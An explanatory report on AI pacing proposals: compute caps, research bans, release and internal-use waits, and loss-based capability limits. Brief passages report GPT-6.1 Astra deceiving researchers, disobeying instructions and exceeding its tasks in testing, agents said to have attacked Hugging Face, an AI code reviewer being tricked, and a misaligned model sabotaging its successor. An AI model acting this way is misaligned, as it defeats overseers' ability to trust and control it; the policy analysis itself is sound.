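If publishing an experiment would reveal details of the company's best models and methods, researchers may avoid using them, and the results would then be less informative about those models. The group would allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design, and start with a minimum of about 5% until the rules worked. It also assumed that the 25% for safety would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on them directly. That would double the real capabilities share from 5% to 10%, even if everyone followed the rules.

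Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that with any constant share, including the later 15%, most of the extra time comes early, while models are still relatively weak. They would rather have it late, when mistakes are more dangerous and better models can help with safety research. They would prefer to limit each company's estimated risk, but concede that this relies on the assessors' judgement and would take longer to prepare.

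### What companies and critics have said

When Anthropic published its compute figures in September, it said it would expect the numbers to change if companies coordinated on pacing. The company thus supports disclosing the shares, but that does not amount to accepting a limit on one of them. Neither the White House Accord nor Anthropic's delay in November caps research compute.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher known for work at Anthropic, would rather stop companies from using risky new models internally than reallocate their compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) reply for the AI Futures Project that caps on research compute are about as good or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while restrictions on using new models do more in the long run, so they would ideally combine the two. They think the choice is close enough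 that advocates should push for whichever is more feasible.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) questions whether the extra safety compute should come out of capabilities research at all. Gan models a company that divides its compute between capabilities, safety and customers, under a regulator that limits both what customers lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. The best rule Gan tests that also cuts capabilities research does at most about one percentage point better. This result challenges the cap, but it follows partly from the limit on delay, which rules out a long slowdown. The sorting problem also remains, because Gan finds that committing to a fixed share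 early has little downside unless safety work also advances capabilities.

IFP, a Washington think tank, would have companies move compute and staff from automated AI research to other work, such as serving customers, only once they crossed a threshold set by the government. The government would identify which kinds of this research pose severe risks and set thresholds for those. This avoids giving up benefits before there is a danger, but people could dispute the thresholds.

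Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that it is much easier to like the idea of pacing than to defend any of the "many flawed mechanisms" for doing it. The capabilities share is at least a mechanism specific enough to criticize.

### When the cap lifts

A cap on research does not stop a company from buying chips. Suppose the company with 100,000 chips quadruples its computing power during a year under the cap. By the end, it has the equivalent of 400,000 chips and uses 60,000 of them for capabilities research. If the cap then ends and the share returns to 66%, the number used for capabilities research immediately rises to 264,000, which is 4.4 times as many. Without the cap, the company would have reached that number gradually, giving safety staff and regulators much more time to react.

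*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published in July by the research organisation Forethought, makes this criticism of Plan A, the group's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. The two countries would pause software progress just before an intelligence explosion while building up huge amounts of compute. Forethought compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then using dry wood to build structures for studying it. The compute might help to make AI safer, but if the deal collapsed, the compute would make the intelligence explosion much faster.

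Lifland and colleagues accept that unused compute is a danger, especially under an international agreement that might last for years. For such an agreement, they propose "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to destroy chips if the deal fails. They consider this less important for a shorter slowdown within one country. A voluntary pledge would not be backed by such a threat.

If a pledge only delays training runs, researchers can accumulate new methods that they have not yet used in a large model. Lifland calls this a software overhang and warns that it could cause a burst of progress when training resumes, or that China could steal the methods in the meantime. A cap on research compute reduces this problem because it slows the experiments that produce the methods. The cap still leaves the company with its chips, but a verifier can count chips more easily than methods.

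How quickly a company can return to research after the cap also depends on where the chips go during it. A company can put idle chips to work on research the same day, but it has to turn customers away to take back chips that serve them. The pledge can slow the return further by raising the cap in steps. At five percentage points a month, going from 15% back to 66% would take a little over ten months, and the auditor could keep publishing the share during that time.

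## Restricting kinds of research

A cap on research compute limits how much a company can experiment, but not which experiments it runs. The company can use its limited compute on its most promising ideas, and one good idea can matter more than a large increase in compute. Some proposals therefore restrict the research itself, by its subject or by what it is likely to produce.

### Better methods loosen the other limits

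Better methods let developers build more capable AI under any fixed FLOP limit, so the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI also bans some research. They assume, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so the smallest cluster worth monitoring shrinks at the same rate. If a verifier has to watch every group of 1,000 chips today, it will have to watch every group of about 110 in two years.

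The fall may be much steeper. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025, counted gains from post-training, and estimated progress at 16 to 60 times a year. Even at 16 times a year, the verifier would be looking for groups of four chips after two years. These figures measure how fast developers catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached. Progress at the frontier is probably slower, because developers there have no stronger model to learn from.

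Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, a gain equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They also worry that an approach other than deep learning might need far less compute and so escape limits on training runs.

A limit on training may even encourage this research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's point that companies could look for better ways to train while a pretraining limit is in force, which would build up a software overhang.

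Restricting research without restricting compute may not work either. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements helped more in larger training runs. A company that stops looking for new methods can therefore get more from its existing ones by adding chips. Forethought treats this as moderate evidence that limits on algorithms alone would be ineffective.

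A ban that covers only research on algorithms would also leave research on training data unrestricted. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the proportions may differ for frontier models.

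### What the proposals would prohibit

MIRI's draft restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance", where ASI is artificial superintelligence. It names four kinds:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically cut the compute it needs;
- methods for training across many scattered sites, or for evading the FLOP limits;
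- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international office would sort this research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work. Governments would have to prevent prohibited work and could not fund, teach or publish it. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay unrestricted if it did not advance general capabilities. The office could revise these boundaries as the field changed.

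A narrower proposal comes from Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They would add a limit on progress in pretraining algorithms to a limit on pretraining loss, and the AI Futures Project has published an operational version. Any such limit needs a measure of progress, and one possibility is to compare how much compute two methods need to reach the same loss:

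gain = compute needed with the old method ÷ compute needed with the new method

If the old method needs 10²¹ FLOP and the new one 5 × 10²⁰, the gain is 2. A company could promise to stop any line of work whose gain passed 1.1. However, a method with a gain of 1.1 in a small test might have a much larger gain in a frontier run, for the reason Forethought gives. The limit would also not cover post-training. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

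In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach human performance. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set clear rules. Individuals who violated or circumvented the bans would face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

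The bill's definition describes a finished system, so a researcher would have to guess whether an experiment led towards one. The phrase "a broad range" is also vague enough for a prosecutor to argue that models already on sale qualify.

Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies do not understand their own systems well enough to protect the public. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the complaint calls unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims.

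EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems. The second request depends on who does the research, so its effect depends on how "autonomously" is defined. An engineer who approves a hundred agent-written experiments in one morning is still technically in charge of them.

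### Topic, purpose or expected result

A drafter can define prohibited research by its topic, by the researchers' purpose or by the result that experts expect.

| Definition | Possible wording | What a verifier examines | How a company could get around it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic | "No research on training across several data centres" | The subject of the code and experiments | Make the same advance under another heading |
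| Purpose | "No research intended to make models more capable" | Plans, messages and interviews | Give the project another purpose |
| Expected result | "No research likely to cut training compute by a tenth" | A forecast made before the work starts | Find an expert with a modest forecast |

Restrictions by topic are the easiest of these to check, and scientists have accepted them before. Scher and colleagues mention the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, whose voluntary guidelines prohibited certain experiments, such as cloning DNA that contained toxin genes. A list of banned topics works well if only a few known subjects are dangerous. In AI, an advance can come from model design, data, reinforcement learning or a better way of rounding numbers, so a complete list would cover most of the field.

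A rule based on purpose can be evaded by giving the work an innocent explanation, as Russia did with its missile tests. It also permits work by an honest team that expects a dangerous side effect but isn't aiming for it. A rule based on expected results comes closest to the danger and covers that team, but someone has to predict what an experiment will find. Most of MIRI's first category depends on such a prediction, while its two categories on chips are defined by topic.

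### How the virus research pauses worked

The US government used an expected-result definition when it paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new or stronger abilities. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House announced that it would provide no new funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Because the definition covered only these viruses, officials did not have to predict the results of research on others.

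The pause stopped 21 projects. Over the next three years, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so some researchers wanted to adapt the virus to mice in order to test treatments. This adaptation makes the virus more harmful to a mammal, so the work fell within the pause's definition even though its main use was medical. The pause allowed exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security, so officials could correct this overreach case by case. But they exempted almost half the projects, which suggests that the definition covered much work the government did not want to stop.

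One dispute over what the pause covered lasted for years. In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, whether the pause applied to its plan to work with partners in Wuhan on combining parts of different bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth argued that it did not, and NIH agreed, partly because similar combined viruses had turned out to be less harmful. But if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent, NIH required EcoHealth to stop the work and report the virus.

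NIH disclosed in 2021 that mice infected with one of the combined viruses had become sicker than mice infected with the original. It called the result unexpected and said EcoHealth had failed to report it promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018. In Senate hearings that year, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute that funded the work, argued over whether it had been gain-of-function research. They agreed on much of what the laboratory had done but disagreed about which definition applied and what an expert should have anticipated.

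The government replaced the pause with case-by-case review in December 2017 but kept the phrase "reasonably anticipated". In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that funding agencies still had no standard for interpreting it. Under a policy published in 2024, an outcome was reasonably anticipated if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", which excluded outcomes that were possible but highly unlikely.

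That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and a replacement policy within 120 days. The order covers research that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. Coverage thus depends on a study's purpose and actual results rather than a forecast of its results. NIH suspended dozens of studies that summer, including some on tuberculosis, and the 120 days passed without a new policy.

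In January 2012, after two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, 39 influenza researchers voluntarily agreed to stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year, and no breach became public. They had several advantages over AI companies. Their community was small, and the experiments needed high-security laboratories. Scientists also gain little from a result they cannot publish, whereas an AI company can profit from a secret training method for years.

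### Testing the definitions on AI research

The EcoHealth condition is worth copying because it did not depend on the forecast being right. An AI pledge could combine a forecast with a similar stop rule:

> We will not pursue research that independent experts would give a non-trivial chance of cutting the compute needed for a given capability by more than a tenth. If any other work produces such a reduction, we will stop that work, tell the auditor within three days and not use the method in training. This covers every job run by us or on our behalf, whether a person or an AI agent started it.

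Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team now works largely on immediate safety problems, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Suppose a team traces an unwanted behaviour to a set of training documents, and removing them also lets the model learn 20% faster. A topic ban on training methods might not cover the study, and a purpose test would clearly allow it. Experts would probably not have predicted the gain, so the forecast would allow it too. The stop rule applies once the team measures the gain. The company then has to leave the harmful documents in its training data or ask for an exception, which a sensible pledge would let the auditor grant.

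An evaluation suite that tests whether a model can do AI research can also be used to train a model to do it, because reinforcement learning also needs realistic tasks and a program that scores the answers. Banning such suites would prevent evaluators from detecting a dangerous ability, so the pledge should allow the company to build them but not to train on them. An auditor can look for the tasks in the datasets listed for each training job. An outside evaluator could also keep some of the tasks private, although this would not stop the company from writing similar ones.

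A definition based on purpose may fail completely when AI agents do the research. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a slow program, and the agent runs 200 small experiments overnight and finds a better training method. Nobody at the company intended the research, and a court could take a long time to decide whether the agent did. The last sentence of the example pledge avoids this question by making the company responsible for every job. Dean and Larsen's proposed log would help, because it records which agent started each job. The company also has to notice the research in time. The nonprofits' complaint alleges that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and agents could run many experiments in that time. Anthropic's published figures on overseeing its agents could show whether a three-day deadline is realistic.

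### What evidence an idea leaves

Inspectors cannot tell when a researcher has an idea. Testing the idea usually takes chips, but often not many. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers could have worked out about half of the innovations in two well-known models with fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight such chips running at 40% of full speed would reach that total in less than four days and cost about $2,000. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

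Larger tests are easier to detect, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale. A team that wants to improve a frontier model eventually has to try its idea on many more chips. Research also leaves evidence in notes, code and messages, and few people can do it. Scher estimates that the number relevant to the frontier is in the thousands or tens of thousands.

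Scher's paper lists 28 ways to check a research ban. Some need a government, such as search warrants, sting operations and communications intelligence. A company under a voluntary pledge could still accept several of the others:

- registering research plans with the auditor before work begins;
- letting an AI system review its code and report only possible violations, which protects trade secrets;
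- having at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no prohibited work is under way;
- letting outsiders test its models for gains that the declared work does not explain.

The signed statements require few resources, but Scher expects them to be ineffective against a highly competent cheater. The AI reviewer could miss violations, or a clever user could trick it. Unexplained gains in capability justify further questions but don't prove a violation, because nobody can predict precisely how capable a model should be.

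Checking where a company uses an idea is more promising. A new training method is most useful in a large run, and large runs are the easiest to monitor. A company could deposit its training code with the auditor when the pause begins, and the auditor could check each later run for methods that the deposited code lacks. MIRI's agreement similarly has inspectors confirm that medium-sized runs use only approved methods. Checking runs against the deposited code would keep new methods out of the company's large models during the pause, but it would not detect their discovery, so the company could still end the pause with a stock of unused ideas.

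AI systems that do research can make violations easier to detect in some ways and harder in others. An agent's reasoning and commands can be logged, unlike a person's thoughts, and Scher notes that close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people. But a capable model needs no human colleagues who might blow the whistle. Once such models exist, anyone with a copy and some hidden chips can do the restricted research.

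### Objections to restricting research

The broadest objection is that people should be free to investigate, publish and teach. American law has never fully settled how far the government may restrict these freedoms. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. MIRI's proposed ban on teaching and publishing would raise the same constitutional question for a much larger field.

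Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that AI improves through both compute and algorithms, so a halt that leaves either one unrestricted will fail. This argument is persuasive for a halt meant to last decades, but much weaker for a six-month pause, where a lower compute limit can compensate for better methods.

Surveillance is a more practical worry. Tracking researchers' jobs, interviewing them and reading their code would give a government tools for political repression, and Scher and colleagues themselves warn of this and of the suppression of legitimate research. They answer that the present course is more dangerous, because whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, would have unprecedented power. They suggest limiting the risk of repression through narrow legal powers, international control and openness. Their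 comparison will convince only people who think that superintelligence is near and that its owners could control it, though they also argue for the ban on the ground that superintelligence would not be controllable.

Scientists have a different complaint, which is that a ban aimed at a few dangerous experiments also stops useful related work. The virus pauses support this complaint. MIRI's exemption for specific applications would protect a team training a model to read X-rays, but not safety researchers whose results also improve general models. A reviewer who fears blame for a disaster will also tend to refuse doubtful cases. The pledge can reduce this harm by setting a deadline for each decision and allowing an appeal to a second panel.

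A voluntary pledge avoids much of the constitutional problem because a company may choose what its own staff study, but it lacks the deterrent effect of a law. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, partly because investors and most researchers would leave the field. Under a pledge, a researcher who disagrees with the pause can resign and take their ideas to a competitor that never signed.

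## Restricting release and internal use

A pledge can restrict what a company does with a trained model without restricting training or research. The company might promise not to release the model to customers, or not to let its own staff use it for certain work. Anyone with an account can check whether the model has been released. Outsiders cannot see internal use, so to check it they depend on the company's records or on someone inside the company.

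CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported a six-week delay to public release and employees' use, but the six weeks applied to pretraining. Anthropic had separately paused the "general release" of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough, and delayed "full internal deployment" of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. A pause in "general" release still allows previews for selected customers, and a delay in "full" deployment still allows partial deployment, which could mean ten engineers or a thousand.

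### What a withheld release stops

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, soon after GPT-6 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on 28 September that, for safety reasons, it would not release the model. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks during internal testing.

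Shelving the release of GPT-6.1 kept it away from customers, so criminals could not misuse it through an account and competitors could not train their own models on its answers. But a thief could still steal the weights, and a decision not to release a model does not require the company's own staff to stop using it. Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 had not been released, but not whether OpenAI's engineers were using it to build the next model.

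This gap matters especially for GPT-6.1 because, as Gangwar notes, people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 at handling tasks without human help. A company wants the same ability in a model that does research. The reported faults are also a reason for caution inside the company, where a model that oversteps its task may be able to reach the company's code and weights.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz. If it is at least as capable as the model planned for October, customers got that level of capability between a day and two months later than planned. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch over safety. But OpenAI could have made GPT-6.2 by training GPT-6.1 further, by using GPT-6.1 as a research assistant, or by going back to an earlier checkpoint, and customers cannot tell which, so the episode is very weak evidence about whether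 OpenAI's development slowed.

A pause in releases could speed up research for a while, because the company could run experiments on chips that would otherwise have served the new model to customers. The lost revenue would slow research, but that effect would take longer to appear. The public would also know less about what models the company has.

Restricting release still makes sense if the main danger is misuse by customers. The pledge should define release as giving access to anyone outside the company, including partners and preview users, and should count new weights served under an existing product name. A verifier with an ordinary account can look for such a swap by asking the product the same questions every day and watching for a sudden change in the answers. The pledge should include a separate, stricter promise about downloadable weights because the company can't take them back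 once it releases them.

Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess the risks each time they began to deploy a new frontier model internally, and would let the government block internal deployments as well as releases. Lifland supports this power but expects disputed judgement calls, given the state of risk-assessment science.

### The wording of the waits

Amodei also proposed a simpler restriction on internal use, a waiting period, and Häggström quotes a voluntary and a legal version. In the voluntary version, Anthropic promises that for 14 days "after training" any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not "apply that model to research aimed at improving the capabilities" of later models. In the legal version, a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" could not "be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" during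 the waiting period. That period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

Anthropic could lengthen its 14-day wait, but it calls the wait an experiment and has not said how long it will keep the practice. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from competitors and investors.

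**"Advances the frontier"** could refer to Anthropic's own frontier or the whole industry's. If it means the industry's, a company slightly behind its rivals could make a large improvement without having to wait. Since Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run, the first model to test the promise may well be an existing one with more post-training, and the phrase is hardest to apply to such models.

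The legal version requires "significantly greater" capabilities but doesn't specify which model to compare against. Suppose a significant gain means five points on some agreed test, and a company improves its model by two points a month. If an auditor compares each monthly version with the previous one, no version has to wait, even though the model gains 12 points in six months. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), solves this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. The third monthly version is six points ahead of that model, so the rule covers it. Developers who wrongly claimed that a model was not covered would face a penalty, and a minimum capability level would exempt harmless models.

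The promise applies "after training", so read literally it restricts only the 14 days that follow training. It does not forbid using a half-trained model for research in the weeks before, though Anthropic surely does not intend to allow that. Training also has no obvious end. A company can finish pretraining in March, finish a first round of post-training in April and keep updating the model all year.

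The rule annawang prefers needs no end date. A company files a hash (a short fingerprint) of each checkpoint's weights with an auditor, and for a set number of days afterward it may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. It may keep training the checkpoint during that time. Stopping the training as well would encourage developers to set aside fewer checkpoints for testing, and would let unused methods build up.

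**"Apply that model to research aimed at improving the capabilities."** This defines the research by its purpose, and the usual weakness of such definitions is that the company knows its purpose best. Amodei's essay lists AI work that companies have done for years, which it presents as unremarkable, such as making the calculations on their chips more efficient and writing code that filters data. Both help to produce better models. A company could say that its efficiency work is aimed at saving money, and so use its new model for that work immediately. The legal wording, "used to enhance", depends on the effect rather than the aim, so it would be harder to avoid in this way.

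If a rule allows only safety testing, the auditor can skip most of this sorting. But the company's product teams also have to wait for the new model, as do safety researchers who want to use it as an assistant rather than test it.

### How much time a wait buys

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waits in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which simulates how AI progress accelerates as AI does more of the research. In their analysis, a company waits before using each new frontier model for AI research and meanwhile continues its research with the best model it has already deployed. A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form would not give the extra year or two that he hoped for from pacing in September.

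Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, gives similar estimates for two earlier milestones:

| Source | Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland | AI fully automates AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60–90 days) |
| Lifland | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | about 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) |
| Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

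The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks because both analyses rely on the same group's modelling. Lifland's figures are also medians of very wide distributions. The figures for the longer wait generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The delay would be shorter if a company applied the wait only to models it considered significantly better.

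The delays are small because the company's researchers still have the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research 2 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 2.2 times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company does the equivalent of 120 days of unaided research instead of 132. With the new model, it makes up the missing 12 days of research in about five and a half days, so the wait sets it back less than a week. If the old model had made research only 1.1 times as fast, the same wait would have set the company back 30 days.

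These losses add up because every new model brings another wait, and a late model also delays the successor it would have helped to build. The total delay can therefore reach about twice the length of a single wait. Häggström's figure of 84 days comes from multiplying six waits by 14 days, which assumes that nothing advances during them. The simulated delay is less than half of that.

At the rate in the simulation, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting almost six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, because the 60-day wait delays superintelligence less per day of waiting than the 14-day one does. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter rule, which annawang quotes, allowing only AIs trained at least nine months earlier to do or assist with AI research.

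All of these results depend on a forecast of what would happen without a wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean roughly the point when a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They published the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

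Changing one assumption can move the dates a lot. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) includes a variant in which AI is slower to learn which research results will prove valuable in real use, because that is hard to measure and therefore hard to train for. Without any pacing, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029 in this variant, compared with June 2027 if this kind of judgement improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes. That 20-month difference is almost five times the delay from a 60-day wait. A slower takeoff could make the waits more or less effective, because there would be more new models, and so more waits, but each old model would be closer in ability to its replacement.

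### The case for waiting anyway

Lifland wants a longer wait but calls the 14-day one "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. To keep its promise, Anthropic has to decide which models qualify, block them from certain uses and record what its staff do with them. It would have to do the same for a 90-day wait, and it is better to find mistakes while the stakes are lower.

A fixed wait also has more effect as progress accelerates. When models improve slowly, the previous one is almost as good as the new one. If they improve four times as fast, researchers who have to use a 60-day-old model go without what would have been eight months of progress at the earlier rate. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, and the comparison works in this sense. By contrast, most of the delay from a constant cap on research compute comes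 early.

The safety argument doesn't depend on the forecasts. A badly misaligned model that helps build its successor, by writing training code, filtering data or grading the successor's answers, could introduce faults that are hard to find later. According to The Straits Times, Amodei thinks even a limited delay is enough to prevent a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. annawang considers the minimum testing period the main point of the rule. It could start at 10 days and rise to 90, because short tests can miss some problems, such as those that appear when many agents work together or when a model works on one task for a long time.

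Anthropic's promise falls short as a safety check because it allows the company to use the model for research on the fifteenth day, whatever the tests have found. Anthropic might well hold the model back if the results were bad, as it did when it limited one model's internal use, but the promise does not require it to. A better clause would require both the 14-day wait and a written finding by an outside evaluator that the tests revealed no serious problem. Unlike the number of days, the evaluator's judgement would be open to dispute.

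A strict wait could do harm in an emergency, for example if a model were already causing damage and the company had just trained a version that could stop it. Under annawang's rule, the auditor could permit the early release of one named checkpoint for that incident only, and a standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

### Five ways around a wait

The log that Dean and Larsen propose for research compute would also help to check a wait, and a supplement to their proposal covers this use. When the company uses a model itself, the log would record the same details as for customer use, including the transcript and whether the results feed into training, plus any research jobs that the model launched. If the entries cover all of the company's chips, an auditor can use them to check for five likely evasions.

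If a company kept training a model and never declared it finished, the 14 days in Anthropic's wording would never begin, and the company could use the model throughout. The log would contain records of heavy staff use of a model whose training jobs were still running. If the company has to file a hash for each checkpoint, the auditor can subtract the filing date from the date of first use. Under a 14-day rule, any difference below 14 days is a breach unless the use was safety testing.

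A developer can use an early checkpoint that already has most of the new model's abilities, perhaps under a name that suggests an old model. A log that records only names would not reveal this. If the log records the hash of the weights behind every request, the early checkpoint appears as an unregistered file. The auditor should still load and test a few of the registered files, because a hash identifies a file but doesn't show how capable the model is.

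Passing the new model's abilities to an older one is harder to catch. The new model writes worked solutions, the company trains the old model on them, and researchers then use the old model, which has already completed its wait. The company could argue that it never applied the new model to research. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, writing a billion tokens of solutions takes only about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly half an hour on 1,000 chips, so an auditor looking for unusually heavy use would probably miss it. But the log should show that the text was used for training, and the old model's next training job should list the text as a dataset. The pledge can close this loophole by treating any model trained on the new model's output as new.

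The fourth evasion is to label research as testing. Evaluators need to know whether a model can do AI research, and the obvious way to find out is to give it research to do. An engineer could therefore give the model a real unsolved problem and call the session an evaluation. The transcript would look the same whether the session was meant as research or as a test, so the auditor should check how the result was used. If code from a test session turns up in a later training job, the session was research in effect. The amount of testing is another clue. If the company used 50,000 chip-hours to test its last model and two million to test this one, it should have to explain the increase. Neither check would catch an engineer who reads a transcript, remembers a good idea and tries it a week later.

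Finally, a company can let a partner do the work. Anthropic's promise covers what "we" do, so a contractor with access to the new model could run the experiments and sell Anthropic the results. If the contractor uses Anthropic's servers, the log would show a customer account used heavily for research tasks, and payment records would show Anthropic paying the contractor. If the contractor has its own copy of the weights, Anthropic's log would not record the contractor's use of that copy, so the pledge should require any partner with a copy to keep the same log.

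Rivals could benefit even without any arrangement. If Anthropic released a model publicly on the day it finished training, its own researchers would have to wait 14 days to use it, while a competitor's researchers could start immediately. The proposed legal wording would protect against this by applying to the competitor too. A company acting alone could get much the same protection by promising not to release a model until its internal wait ends.

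## Restricting measured capability

A waiting period delays the use of a model that already exists. A company could instead promise not to build any model above a certain level of ability. Below that level, it would stay free to choose its chips, data and methods. Unlike a training compute threshold, this limit would not allow more capable models as training methods improve.

The drafter then needs a numerical measure of capability. The main candidates are pretraining loss, which developers have long used to guide their research, and indexes that combine scores from many tests.

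### A limit based on loss

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using loss as the measure of capability (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then move on to the next limit.

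Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from models getting better at predicting text, so loss should track general intelligence regardless of how much of the research AI does. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be, and expects today's main auditing methods to work less well in that range. The range suggests where a first limit might go, but the industry would have to agree on the number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Altman as hoping the industry will agree, which is weaker than a promise that OpenAI will observe a limit.

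Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate loss, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester shows the model the start of the sentence and looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then does the same for every other token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

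Suppose each word is one token and the model gives the last three words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, about 1.53. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 4.6, so the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 4.6 equally likely words. By the same formula, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the right token, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

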